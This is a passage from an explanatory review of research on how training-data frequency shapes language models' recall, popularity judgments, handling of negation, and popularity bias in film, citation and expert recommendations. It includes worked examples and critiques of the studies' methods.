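The added PopQA text contained the same questions that the researchers later asked, so the models could have memorized the wording instead of learning the facts. A test with invented people suggests that models can also learn facts from added text. After training on differently worded versions of each person's biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply personal details. But models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, scored no better than chance on the original questions.

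Wei and colleagues also compared passages from popular and unpopular books. They expected models to memorise passages from popular books more easily, since other texts would discuss those books. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger one memorised passages from popular books only slightly better. Repetition of the passage itself affected memorisation far more than the book's popularity did.

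### Asking a model what is popular

These experiments help explain why models know more about popular entities, but they don't show why a model would choose a famous name over a less famous one. Mozafari and colleagues studied a step in between: whether a model's judgments of popularity reflect its training text.

They drew 5,000 entities at random from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organisations, works of art and products. From each type they kept the 200 that the OLMo training text mentions most often and the 200 it mentions least often, for a total of 2,000. They then asked two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, about the entities in two ways.

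The researchers used two methods to get popularity judgments from the model. In the first, they asked it to score an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, repeated the question three times, and averaged the answers. In the second, they showed it two entities and asked which was more popular, three times for each pair, and took the majority answer.

To turn the comparisons into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each item a strength, s. The probability that item i beats item j is

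P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

The method finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Suppose a model compares three cities, with 15 comparisons for each pair:

| Pair | Result | Strengths | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Lyon | Paris wins 10, Lyon 5 | 4 and 2 | 4/6 = 67% |
| Lyon and Nancy | Lyon wins 10, Nancy 5 | 2 and 1 | 2/3 = 67% |
| Paris and Nancy | Paris wins 12, Nancy 3 | 4 and 1 | 4/5 = 80% |

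Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly. Only the ratios matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would fit just as well. When every item is compared with every other item equally often, as here, the final order is the same as the order by number of wins.

The next table gives the rank correlation of each measure with pretraining exposure, averaged over the five types. Page views are included for comparison.

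| Measure | All entities | Most mentioned | Least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.408 | 0.101 |
| Scores, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.235 |
| Comparisons, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.450 | 0.283 |
| Scores, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.358 | 0.243 |
| Comparisons, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.509 | 0.308 |

The comparisons followed pretraining exposure more closely than the scores did, and the larger model's judgments followed it more closely than the smaller model's. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure largely explains the models' judgments, and that these judgments match exposure better than they match popularity on Wikipedia.

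### Testing the conclusion

The choice of entities inflates the correlation between page views and exposure, and it also affects the other correlations for all entities. Suppose a model perfectly separated the 200 most mentioned entities from the 200 least mentioned, but ordered each group at random. Its correlation with exposure would still be about 0.75, because three-quarters of the variation in rank lies between the two groups. The 32B model's correlation of 0.795 is therefore only slightly higher than a simple division into famous and obscure entities would produce.

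The correlations within each group, 0.509 and 0.308, are more informative. They show that the model's judgments contain finer information about exposure, though not much. Among the least mentioned entities, the correlation was 0.481 for products but only 0.137 for people.

The claim that judgments agree more with exposure than with page views has a more serious problem. It requires a comparison of two figures: the correlation between judgments and exposure, and the correlation between judgments and page views. Mozafari and colleagues report the first but not the second. They compare the first with the correlation between page views and exposure, which has nothing to do with the model. Five invented entities show how this can mislead:

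| Entity | Rank in training text | Rank by model's judgments | Rank by page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The model's ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with page views and 0.8 with the training text, so it agrees more with page views. The study's reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion, because it compares the model's correlation with the text to the correlation between page views and the text, which is only 0.6.

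The same could be true of the real data. Given correlations of 0.795 and 0.755 with exposure, the correlation between the 32B model's judgments and page views could mathematically be anything from 0.20 to more than 0.99. The figures within the two groups don't settle the question either. The team could easily calculate the missing correlation from the data it already has.

Even a complete set of correlations would not show what causes the preference. People both read and write more about famous entities, and a model can also learn that an entity is popular from a text that says so. One article that calls a singer world-famous could influence the model's judgment as much as many brief mentions.

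### From judging to favouring

Judging that an entity is popular is also different from favouring it. A model can correctly say that Sydney is better known than Canberra without favouring Sydney. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that differences between model families in their multiple-choice tests "likely" come from differences in the training texts, but this is a conjecture.

Wrong answers to open questions are more direct evidence of what models favour. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They report that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named an entity more popular than the right one. They estimated an entity's popularity by counting the Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to it.

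About half of wrong answers would be more popular than the right ones if a model guessed from the same range of entities, so 40% is no sign of a preference. The medians for the questions that ChatGPT got wrong show how much the result depends on the subject:

| Question | Popularity of right answer | Popularity of ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 |
| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 |
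| Birthplace of a player | 75 | 186 |

When ChatGPT named the wrong director, it usually named an obscure one. It clearly favoured popular answers only for birthplaces, where a large city is a sensible guess because more people are born there.

How often an answer is mentioned with the subject may matter more than how famous the answer is. Ni and colleagues found that, for films and songs, ChatGPT was more confident in a wrong answer if Wikipedia often mentioned that answer in the same article as the subject. Once they accounted for these shared mentions, the answer's own popularity had little effect, or a slightly negative one. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, likewise found that models, including larger ones, prefer words that often occur with the subject over the correct answer. Extra training on data chosen to reduce this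 bias helped models memorise the rare facts in that data, but did not help them recall other rare facts.

A direct test would combine two of these designs. Researchers could add invented people to a training text, randomly varying how often each one appears, and then offer their names as wrong options in multiple-choice questions. If the model chose the frequently mentioned names more often, that would show that frequency caused the preference.

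### The law of knowledge overshadowing

Experiments on knowledge overshadowing come close to that test, because they control how often statements appear in the training data and record the wrong answers. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for cases where a common association displaces a rarer one. In one test, five training statements place different events in Dubai and a sixth places another event in Istanbul. When asked about the sixth event, a model may answer "Dubai".

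The law concerns the relative popularity P, the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, which is 5 in this example. The error measure, R, is the share of rare prompts that receive the common answer, divided by the share of common prompts that receive it. If a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events, R is 0.45/0.90, or 50%. The division allows for models that have not learned the common answer well. The law is

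R(P) = α log(P / P꜀),

where α sets how steeply errors rise and P꜀ is the ratio at which the formula gives zero. With invented values of α = 0.3 and P꜀ = 0.5 and logarithms to base 10, R is 30% at a ratio of 5:1 and 60% at 50:1. Every tenfold increase adds the same 30 points. At 5,000:1 the formula would give 120%, meaning that the model gives the common answer more often where it is wrong than where it is right. The law can therefore hold only over a limited range.

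To test it, the team trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. Random tokens have no meaning, so no answer is more plausible than another, and the training data contain no false statements. The error rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the ratio. The team then used the fitted law to predict the error rates of models given extra training on ordinary sentences about invented facts. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate.

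This is good evidence that frequency can cause a model to choose a wrong answer. But "Dubai" is popular only in the narrow sense that it is a common answer to one kind of question, and the model may not favour it elsewhere. In this it resembles the favoured fallback answers that Yoon and colleagues found under negation.

The experiments also don't separate the effect of the ratio of common to rare statements from the effect of the number of common statements. Zhang and colleagues' examples have one rare statement for every 2, 5 or 100 common ones, so the number of common statements rises with the ratio. Comparing 10 common statements and 1 rare one with 100 common and 10 rare would separate the two effects.

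Zhang and colleagues propose similar formulas for the effect of model size and of the length of the rest of the prompt relative to the words that distinguish the rare statement. The evidence on size is mixed. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the error rate at a ratio of 100:1 was 95.8% for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 92.7% for one with 2.8 billion. At 10:1, the larger model had the higher error rate, 63.4% compared with 46.6%.

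The stage of training may explain some of this. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured overshadowing repeatedly while training Pythia models on similar random sequences. The error rate rose, in some cases to nearly 100%, and then fell. It both peaked and came back down sooner in larger models.

Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the order in which training corrects errors. Common statements account for most of the error at the start, so the model learns their answer and applies it too widely. After that, rare statements make up a larger share of the remaining error, and training begins to correct them. However, they trained their models on the same small dataset many times. A model that encounters a rare fact only once or twice in training may never correct its errors on rare statements.

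### Negation as the rarer condition

Zhang and colleagues also tested negation, which connects the two biases directly. In the negation task, the common statements answer a question such as "who is a renowned physicist", and a rare one answers "who is not a renowned physicist" with a different name. If the model answers the negated question with the name from the common statements, the affirmative version has overshadowed the negated one.

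The 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues give the error rates, in percent, for models that received extra training on such data:

| Task | Llama 2 7B, 10:1 | Llama 2 7B, 100:1 | Mistral 7B, 10:1 | Mistral 7B, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 45.7 | 70.5 | 36.6 | 59.4 |
| Location of an event | 51.2 | 74.4 | 49.8 | 70.5 |
| Gender of a person | 57.8 | 68.2 | 50.6 | 75.3 |
| Negation | 72.7 | 83.0 | 73.6 | 88.3 |

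Negation had the highest error rates throughout. Making the negated statements rarer increased the errors, so frequency affects how models treat "not". But the error rate was already above 70% at 10:1, and the tenfold change in the ratio added only 10 to 15 points. These experiments had no condition with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so they can't show how much of the problem would remain without the imbalance. The BERT experiment by Kassner and Schütze, which did use equal numbers, suggests that much of it would remain.

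The length formula suggests another reason why models may do so badly on negation. It predicts more overshadowing when the part that distinguishes a question from a more common one is short. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", only the short word "not" distinguishes the question from the much more common affirmative version. If this is the reason, replacing "not" with another short word that changes the answer should produce similar error rates.

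That control is important because the task doesn't require a model to understand negation, only to memorise an arbitrary name as the answer to the negated question. A model could pass by treating "not" as a meaningless label, or fail because it overlooks small differences between prompts of any kind. The results show that frequency can make a model ignore "not", but they provide little evidence about whether it can work out the correct answer to a negated question it has never seen.

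Zhang and colleagues also looked for overshadowing in a version of OLMo without extra training. The model was asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and it replied that the user was referring to Albert Einstein. The researchers counted 11,365 affirmative and 7,265 negated mentions in the training text, a ratio of about 1.6:1. This is one example, and the ratio is lower than any in their controlled experiments, so imbalance seems unlikely to explain this error.

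Their remedy, called CoDA, compares a model's probabilities for the full prompt with those for the same prompt without the overshadowed word. It then favours the answers that the word made more likely. Here is how it would work with invented probabilities for the question about Spain:

| Answer | With "not" | Without "not" | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.41 |
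| Paris | 0.20 | 0.01 | +3.00 |

"Madrid" is still the most likely answer to the negated question, but CoDA would choose "Paris". Like ALiT, CoDA exaggerates the change that "not" produces, but without extra training. Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on questions about time, random sequences, altered proverbs and passages with changed facts. They did not report results for negated questions. On the questions about time, CoDA raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 7B from 41.4% to 65.0%, while the model's MMLU score fell from 42.7% to 41.2%.

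## Popular items in recommendations and citations

The questions in the earlier tests had right answers, so choosing a famous wrong answer was an error. When someone asks a model for a film to watch, a paper to cite or an expert to consult, many answers are acceptable, including famous ones, so researchers have to compare the model's suggestions with a baseline. In the main experiments, language models suggested papers that were more highly cited than the ones people chose, but most of the models tested on films favoured popular titles less than conventional recommendation software did.

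### Choosing a baseline

*A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Klimashevskaia et al., 2023) defines popularity bias by its effects, without specifying how much focus on popular items is too much. A system has this bias when its focus on popular items makes it less useful or harms someone involved, such as a user who gets obvious suggestions or a new artist whom nobody sees.

One possible baseline is the whole catalogue, so that a system is biased if it recommends popular items at a higher rate than others. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, reject this standard because popular items may be what a user wants. They compare the recommendations with the user's own history instead. Their measure, the log popularity difference, is

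Δ = (average log popularity of the recommended items) − (average log popularity of the items in the user's history).

Take an invented user who has watched three films and receives three recommendations, with popularity measured by the number of ratings:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 6.91 |
| Recommended | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 8.29 |

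The difference in log popularity between the recommended films and the ones this user watches is 1.39 with natural logarithms, so the recommended films are typically about four times as popular (e^1.39 ≈ 4). If a typical film in the catalogue has 100 ratings, the recommended films are 40 times as popular as a typical film. Most of that larger figure reflects the user's taste, because the films this user watches are already 10 times as popular as a typical film.

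Taking logarithms keeps a few blockbusters from dominating the result. In the example, one film accounts for 90% of the ratings in the user's history, so an ordinary average would barely reflect the other two. The measure is zero when the recommendations match the history in popularity and negative when they are more obscure.

### Films

Lichtenberg and colleagues tested four language models on MovieLens 10M, a dataset of 10 million ratings of about 10,000 films. They gave each model part of a user's viewing history and asked for ten films the user had not seen. They compared the models with two conventional methods, one that recommends films similar to those the user has watched and one based on users with similar histories. They also compared them with recommending the most popular films to everyone and with choosing films at random.

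The hit rate in the table is the percentage of users for whom at least one of the ten recommended films was among those held back for testing. The third column converts the log popularity difference into a multiple, assuming natural logarithms.

| System | Log popularity difference | Popularity relative to history | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random films | −4.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Most popular films | 1.46 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
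| Similar films | 0.96 | 2.6 | 28.2 |
| Similar users | 0.63 | 1.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 5.4 |

All four models recommended films more popular than the user's usual choices, but three of them did so less than either conventional method. This surprised Lichtenberg and colleagues, who had expected the models' training text to be largely about popular films.

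The models' low hit rates make the result less impressive. A system can score low on this measure by mixing very popular films with very obscure ones. Based on the figures in the table, a list of eight of the most popular films and two random ones would have a difference of about 0.36, slightly lower than Claude 2.1's. Averages alone can't show whether the models matched each user's taste or produced such a mixture.

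The conventional methods also had more information in this comparison, because they could use the ratings of many users, while a language model was given only one person's history. However, the language models may have looked more biased than they were. About one in ten of their suggestions was invalid, and some of these may have been real but obscure films missing from the dataset, which would not have counted towards the average.

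These four models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The models also had to name films from memory, so the recall gap could have affected which films they listed.

Giving the model a list of candidates to rank removes part of this problem. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Recommendation* (2023) reports that the popularity of the candidates still influences the ranking. Their order also matters because models tend to favour items near the top of the list, so a fair test has to shuffle them. *How Can Recommender Systems Benefit from Large Language Models* (2023) describes work that partly reduced the popularity effect by prompting the model to consider the user's history. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) still lists candidate order and pretrained knowledge among the possible sources of unfairness.

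### References in scientific papers

Researchers can measure popularity bias in citations by comparing a model's suggestions with the references a paper actually cites. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) took 166 machine-learning papers that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. They removed the names from the citations in each introduction and asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each citation. About 64% of the suggested references existed. These had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references.

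Part of this gap could come from counting only the real papers, because a model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right. The team therefore told GPT-4 which references did not exist and asked for replacements. This raised the share of real papers to about 87%, and the new suggestions had nearly the same characteristics as the earlier ones. The preference for highly cited papers also remained after the team accounted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

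*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study that covered many more fields. The researchers gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. They could match only 43% of the suggestions to real publications, though their strict matching rules probably missed some real ones. About 90% of the matched references were among the most cited 10% for their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%.

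The size of the bias depends on the baseline. A random choice from the catalogue would land in the top 1% of papers 1% of the time, and GPT-4o's rate was more than 60 times as high. But people also prefer well-known papers, and GPT-4o's rate was somewhat more than twice theirs. The human baseline is more useful here, since it accounts for some papers being cited often because they are relevant to many others.

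To check whether excluding unmatched references had caused the gap in citation counts, the researchers compared GPT-4o's real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of that paper's most cited references. GPT-4o's suggestions still had a higher median citation count. The test is demanding because it removes the least cited human choices and leaves the model's list unchanged.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences held in 2025. They hid one sentence at a time and asked the model to write a replacement with the same number of citations. Another model then judged whether each sentence used its citations to support a claim, to contrast with other work or simply to mention it.

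For the same type of citation, the models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers people chose. The ratio was 4.5 for DeepSeek and 3.6 for GPT-5.1. The gap was largest for supporting citations and much smaller for contrasting ones, where two models, Qwen2.5-72B (0.88) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.78), chose less cited papers than people did.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison groups sentences by type instead of pairing each model's citation with the human one it replaced. The models kept the contrast in only 35% to 51% of contrasting sentences, often making them neutral or supportive instead, so the two groups contain different sentences. Liu and colleagues could also match only 40% of Claude's references to real publications, compared with 87% of the human ones. However, they found the same overall pattern when they limited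 the comparison to sentences for which every model had a match.

The age of the cited papers may explain some of the gap in the other direction. When contrasting, the models cited papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human choices, and older papers have had more time to collect citations. A model also can't recall a paper published after its training ended, while the authors could cite work from the previous month.

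Models can favour famous papers more than people do, but they show much less bias towards the citing authors' own work and that of their direct collaborators. In the same study, such work made up 7% to 10% of human citations, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% of the models' citations. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that earlier studies also found weaker differences by gender, ethnicity and country in models' reference lists than in human ones.

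### Experts

In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to recommend physicists of various kinds and compared their recommendations with all the authors who had published in American Physical Society journals. When asked for the five most influential experts, for senior scientists or for people similar to a famous scientist, the models often recommended physicists who ranked above the 78th percentile in publications, citations and career length.

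Comparing the recommended people with all authors is a poor test of bias, because the requests asked for prominent people. The five most influential physicists should rank far above the 78th percentile of all authors, and a list that matched the whole population would be a bad answer.

Requests that don't call for fame give a better comparison. When Barolo and colleagues asked models for physicists similar to a randomly chosen, little-known woman, the suggestions ranked near the 50th percentile. The models may have adjusted to the request. But invented names that happened to belong to real authors would produce the same result, because randomly chosen authors rank at the 50th percentile on average. The team found that invented names were common in this task.

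Later studies from overlapping groups of researchers developed more formal measures. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, use parity, which compares the make-up of a list with that of a reference population. If p is a group's share of the list and q its share of the population,

parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|.

A value of 1 means that the two match exactly. The study divides physicists into four groups by prominence, with boundaries at the 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles. Here is an invented list:

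| Prominence | Share of population (%) | Share of list (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest half | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Next 30% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Next 15% | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Top 5% | 5 | 60 | 55 |

The differences add up to 140 points, so parity is 1 − 0.70, or 0.30. A list containing only people from the lowest half would score higher, at 0.50. Parity measures how far a list is from the population but not in which direction, and a score of 1 is a strange goal for a request for the top 100 experts.

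Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested 22 models between December 2025 and January 2026, and tried web search with two Gemini models. Search tended to preserve or improve factual accuracy, but the recommended physicists were slightly more alike in their careers and less diverse in gender and ethnicity. The researchers suggest that senior scientists and those in richer countries are easier to find online. Making the models' output more random changed the names from one answer to the next but did not broaden the range of people recommended.

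*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to 43 models, six disciplines and three languages. It measures popularity bias as the share of recommended scholars in the most prominent third of their reference population. A random selection would give 33%. The location in the prompt affected the lists, and prompts set in Japan produced names that were mostly real but heavily weighted towards very productive scholars. The user's language and role made almost no difference.

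As in the first study, a high share of prominent scholars is limited evidence of popularity bias, because the prompt gave a reason to choose them. It asked for scholars with "clear evidence of independent and impactful research". Human experts' answers to the same requests would be a fairer baseline, as authors' own references are for citations.

### A possible feedback loop

If people follow a model's suggestions, popular items could receive more attention and more people could write about them, so the items could appear more often in later models' training data. Conventional recommendation systems raise the same concern because they learn from what people clicked on or bought after earlier recommendations. Sociologists call the general pattern, in which recognition brings more recognition, the Matthew effect.

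The feedback loop makes attention more unequal only if the model favors popular items more than people otherwise would. Suppose a famous paper gets 80% of the citations split between it and a lesser-known rival, and authors then start following a model for half their citations. If the model recommends the famous paper 90% of the time, that paper's share rises to 85%. If the model recommends it 80% of the time, the share stays the same. At 70%, the share falls to 75%.

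The evidence differs between citations and film recommendations. In the citation studies, models usually favoured well-known papers more than authors did, which would widen the gap between well-known and lesser-known papers. In the film study, most models favoured popular titles less than conventional methods did. Replacing those methods with a language model might therefore narrow the gap between popular and lesser-known films, but the recommendations would be much less accurate.

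Some evidence suggests that people follow such advice. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues cite research in which people followed biased hiring recommendations from AI up to 90% of the time, though people may rely on recommendations more in hiring than when choosing a film or a reference. None of the film, citation or scholar experiments described here measured whether people acted on the suggestions.

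The next step, that more attention to an item leads to more text about it, is plausible, but these studies did not test it. Experiments by Wei and colleagues support the last step, that more text about an item improves later models' recall of it. The evidence that more text also affects the models' preferences is weaker.

None of these studies followed the whole loop over time. Lichtenberg and colleagues say they did not model or measure such changes, and Liu and colleagues describe the harm to recent and lesser-known research as a risk. The loop could also become harder to detect, because many researchers now use language models to write, and some of the "human" citations in papers from 2025 may have come from a model. If so, the true difference between models and unaided authors is larger than the measured one.

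### Reasons to favour popular items

As with multiple-choice questions, popularity can be a useful guide when nothing else is known. A film that many people liked is a safer suggestion for a stranger than a random one. A much-cited paper may be the original source of a method, and a newcomer to the field probably needs to read it. Algaba and colleagues found that the references GPT-4o suggested for a paper were about as close to its topic as the paper's own references, so the model was not just listing famous papers regardless of subject.

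Pushing a model towards obscure papers could also make it invent more references, unless it can search a database. Models recall well-known papers more reliably, and in the study of 166 papers, GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a real reference when the reference in the original paper was highly cited.

The film study tested how prompts change the balance between popular and lesser-known films in recommendations. One instruction was to match the popularity of the films the user had already watched, and another was to recommend "indie, niche, or less well-known movies". The table shows the log popularity difference, with the hit rate in brackets.

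| Model | No instruction | Match the user's history | Recommend niche films |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 (6.7%) | 0.44 (5.2%) | −0.78 (0.9%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 (8.1%) | 0.34 (6.5%) | −0.97 (0.5%) |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 (5.7%) | 0.53 (5.9%) | −0.30 (1.0%) |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 (5.4%) | 0.18 (4.4%) | −0.39 (2.0%) |

Asking for a match reduced the bias in every model and usually lowered accuracy slightly. Asking for niche films made the recommendations more obscure than the users' usual choices and removed most of the hits.

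These losses may exaggerate the value of popular recommendations. A suggestion counted as a hit only if the user had already watched and rated the film, which is more likely for popular films. An obscure film the user hadn't seen counted as a miss, even if they would have enjoyed it just as much. Showing users both kinds of list and asking them to rate the films after watching would better measure what the popular titles add.

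## Negation as a sign of a broken stereotype

A negation can be correct and still convey a bias. Calling a garbage man with a high IQ score "not stupid" is accurate, but "smart" would be simpler, and the wording suggests that people expect garbage men to be stupid. Social psychologists documented this habit, stereotype-marking negation, in 2010. A 2025 study found a similar pattern in some language models, although a model could also produce it by ignoring the word "not".

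### The habit in people

People mostly use negation to deny something that somebody has said or might expect. "The train was not late this morning" sounds natural if the train usually runs late, but odd if it is always on time. Beukeboom and colleagues reasoned that a stereotype is also an expectation, so people should use more negations when they describe behaviour that breaks one. *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance* (Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues, 2019) describes the original experiments, which were in Dutch, and a replication of one of them in five languages.

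In one experiment, participants chose the more natural of two sentences, such as "The rock musician did not leave a messy hotel room" and "The rock musician left a neat hotel room." They saw the same pair again with a cleaner in place of the musician. Participants chose the negated sentence more often when the behaviour was unexpected for the person described.

In another experiment, participants read a fact about a person, such as "The professor scored low on the IQ test", and rated how appropriate a negated and an affirmative description of him were. They found "He is not smart" more appropriate for the professor than for a garbage man with the same low score. Affirmative descriptions showed the opposite pattern. The more unexpected a behaviour seemed to participants, the more appropriate they found the negation.

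In a third experiment, participants gave their impressions, in their own words, of a man or a woman who either did jazz ballet or played rugby. They used more negations for the male dancer and the female rugby player. This is the most natural evidence of the three experiments, because participants came up with the negations themselves instead of choosing or rating them.

A fourth experiment tested how negation affects listeners. When a description contained a negation, people inferred that the behaviour was an exception, caused more by the situation than by the person's character. Describing someone as "not stupid" can therefore convey a fact that contradicts a stereotype while leaving the stereotype in place.

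The 2019 replication used the rating task with new materials and 693 adult speakers of English, Dutch, Hungarian, Finnish or Serbian. Each of its six sets combined two people with two behaviours:

| | Washes the dishes right after dinner | Leaves the dishes in the sink for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Housewife | Expected | Unexpected |
| Student | Unexpected | Expected |
| Descriptions to rate | "not messy", "tidy" | "not tidy", "messy" |

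Each behaviour is expected of one person and unexpected of the other, and the descriptions are the same for both. A general dislike of negated sentences would lower the ratings of "not messy" equally for the housewife and the student, so it can't explain a difference between them. Beukeboom and colleagues found the predicted pattern in all five languages. But participants rated the same behaviours for both people, so some may have guessed the study's purpose.

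### Perplexity in eight language models

Wang and colleagues built a dataset of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, each in a negated and an affirmative form, and measured the perplexity that eight language models gave them. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)).

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 have an average log-probability of −1.15, so the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens at each step. A lower perplexity means the text is less surprising to the model.

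Here is how the comparison works with invented perplexities for two descriptions of someone who scored low on an IQ test:

| Person | "He is not smart" | "He is stupid" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor (unexpected) | 30 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Garbage man (expected) | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |

This model assigns higher perplexity to the negation than to the affirmation for both people, perhaps because negated sentences are rarer. But the ratio of the negation's perplexity to the affirmation's is smaller for the professor, which matches the human pattern. Checking only which description has the lower perplexity would miss this difference.

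Wang and colleagues found the pattern in the autoregressive models they tested, which process text from left to right, as GPT does. They found no evidence of it in the encoder models, which are the same type as BERT.

This contrast may partly come from how researchers score sentences. An encoder uses the words on both sides of a blank, so it can't directly give the probability of a whole sentence. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (BehnamGhader and Milios, 2022) uses a common substitute called pseudo-likelihood, which hides each token in turn, takes the model's probability for that token given all the others, and multiplies the results. When an encoder predicts "not" in "He is not stupid", its input already includes "stupid". A left-to-right model has to predict "not" without the next word, which is closer to the position of a speaker about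 to describe someone. Encoders might therefore have learned the same associations without showing them in this kind of score.

### Other ways to get the same pattern

Negated sentences are usually longer as well as rarer. Swapping the people cancels the effect of rarity, but not always the effect of length. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so adding the token "not" means the surprise of the rest of the text is divided by a larger number.

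Suppose the person described has no effect on how a model scores the descriptions. The affirmative description always adds 3 tokens and a total surprise (negative log-probability) of 6, and the negated one always adds 4 tokens and a total surprise of 9. The sentence before the description has 7 tokens. Its total surprise is 24 if the behaviour is expected and 35 if it is not.

| Behaviour | Affirmative, surprise per token | Negated, surprise per token | Affirmative, perplexity | Negated, perplexity |
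|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 30/10 = 3.0 | 33/11 = 3.0 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Unexpected | 41/10 = 4.1 | 44/11 = 4.0 | 60.3 | 54.6 |

The negated version now seems to fit unexpected behaviour better, although the model has no such bias. Scoring only the description's tokens, given the sentence before it, removes the problem. The possible effect on Wang and colleagues' results depends on which tokens they scored.

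A model could also produce the pattern by ignoring "not". Yoon and colleagues found that even recent models often do this when they answer questions. If a model associates the word "stupid" with garbage men more than with professors, it will assign "He is not stupid" a higher probability when "he" is a garbage man, even if it ignores the "not". It may also assign "He is smart" a lower probability for the garbage man. Together, these associations give the same result as the human habit.

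The association is part of the explanation for people too. Beukeboom and colleagues suggest that thinking of a junkie brings "deceitful" to mind, and that "not" then marks this junkie as an exception. To show that a model does the second part, researchers would have to look at the tokens separately. Take two invented models that score descriptions of people with high IQ scores:

| Model | Person | Probability of "not" | Probability of "stupid" after "not" | Both |
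|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Garbage man | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| X | Professor | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Y | Garbage man | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Y | Professor | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The two models give "not stupid" the same probability, and so the same perplexity. In model X, mentioning the garbage man makes a negation more likely before any adjective appears, which matches the human habit. In model Y, it only makes "stupid" more likely, which may just reflect an association between words. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) examines perplexity token by token in this way for several sets of minimal pairs, including 1,286 that contrast a stereotype with a counter-stereotype. The same method would suit Wang and colleagues' sentences.

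### Negation in other tests for stereotypes

Many tests for social bias compare the likelihood a model assigns to the same statement about two groups, and negation can distort these tests. BehnamGhader and Milios tested BERT models trained on English, Greek and Persian. As a completion of "It's better for scientists to be ___", "men" scored higher than "women" in all three, with 75% of the combined score in English, 95% in Greek and 60% in Persian. The models also scored "men" higher when a template about professions was negated. BehnamGhader and Milios conclude that the models, especially the Greek and Persian ones, don't seem to understand negation.

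That conclusion is plausible for models of this age, but the same preference in both versions is weak evidence for it, because a model might favour "men" in almost any sentence. If adding "not" lowered the share for "men" from 75% to 60%, the negation would have had an effect even though "men" was still the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that newer models can answer negated questions wrongly even though some of their internal components process the negation correctly.

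The wording also changed how biased each model appeared. BehnamGhader and Milios summarise bias as the variance of the log-probabilities across groups, where zero means equal treatment. These are their scores for gender with two templates, in which X stands for a word such as "scientists":

| Template | English | Greek | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's better for X to be ___ | 1.45 | 2.16 | 0.29 |
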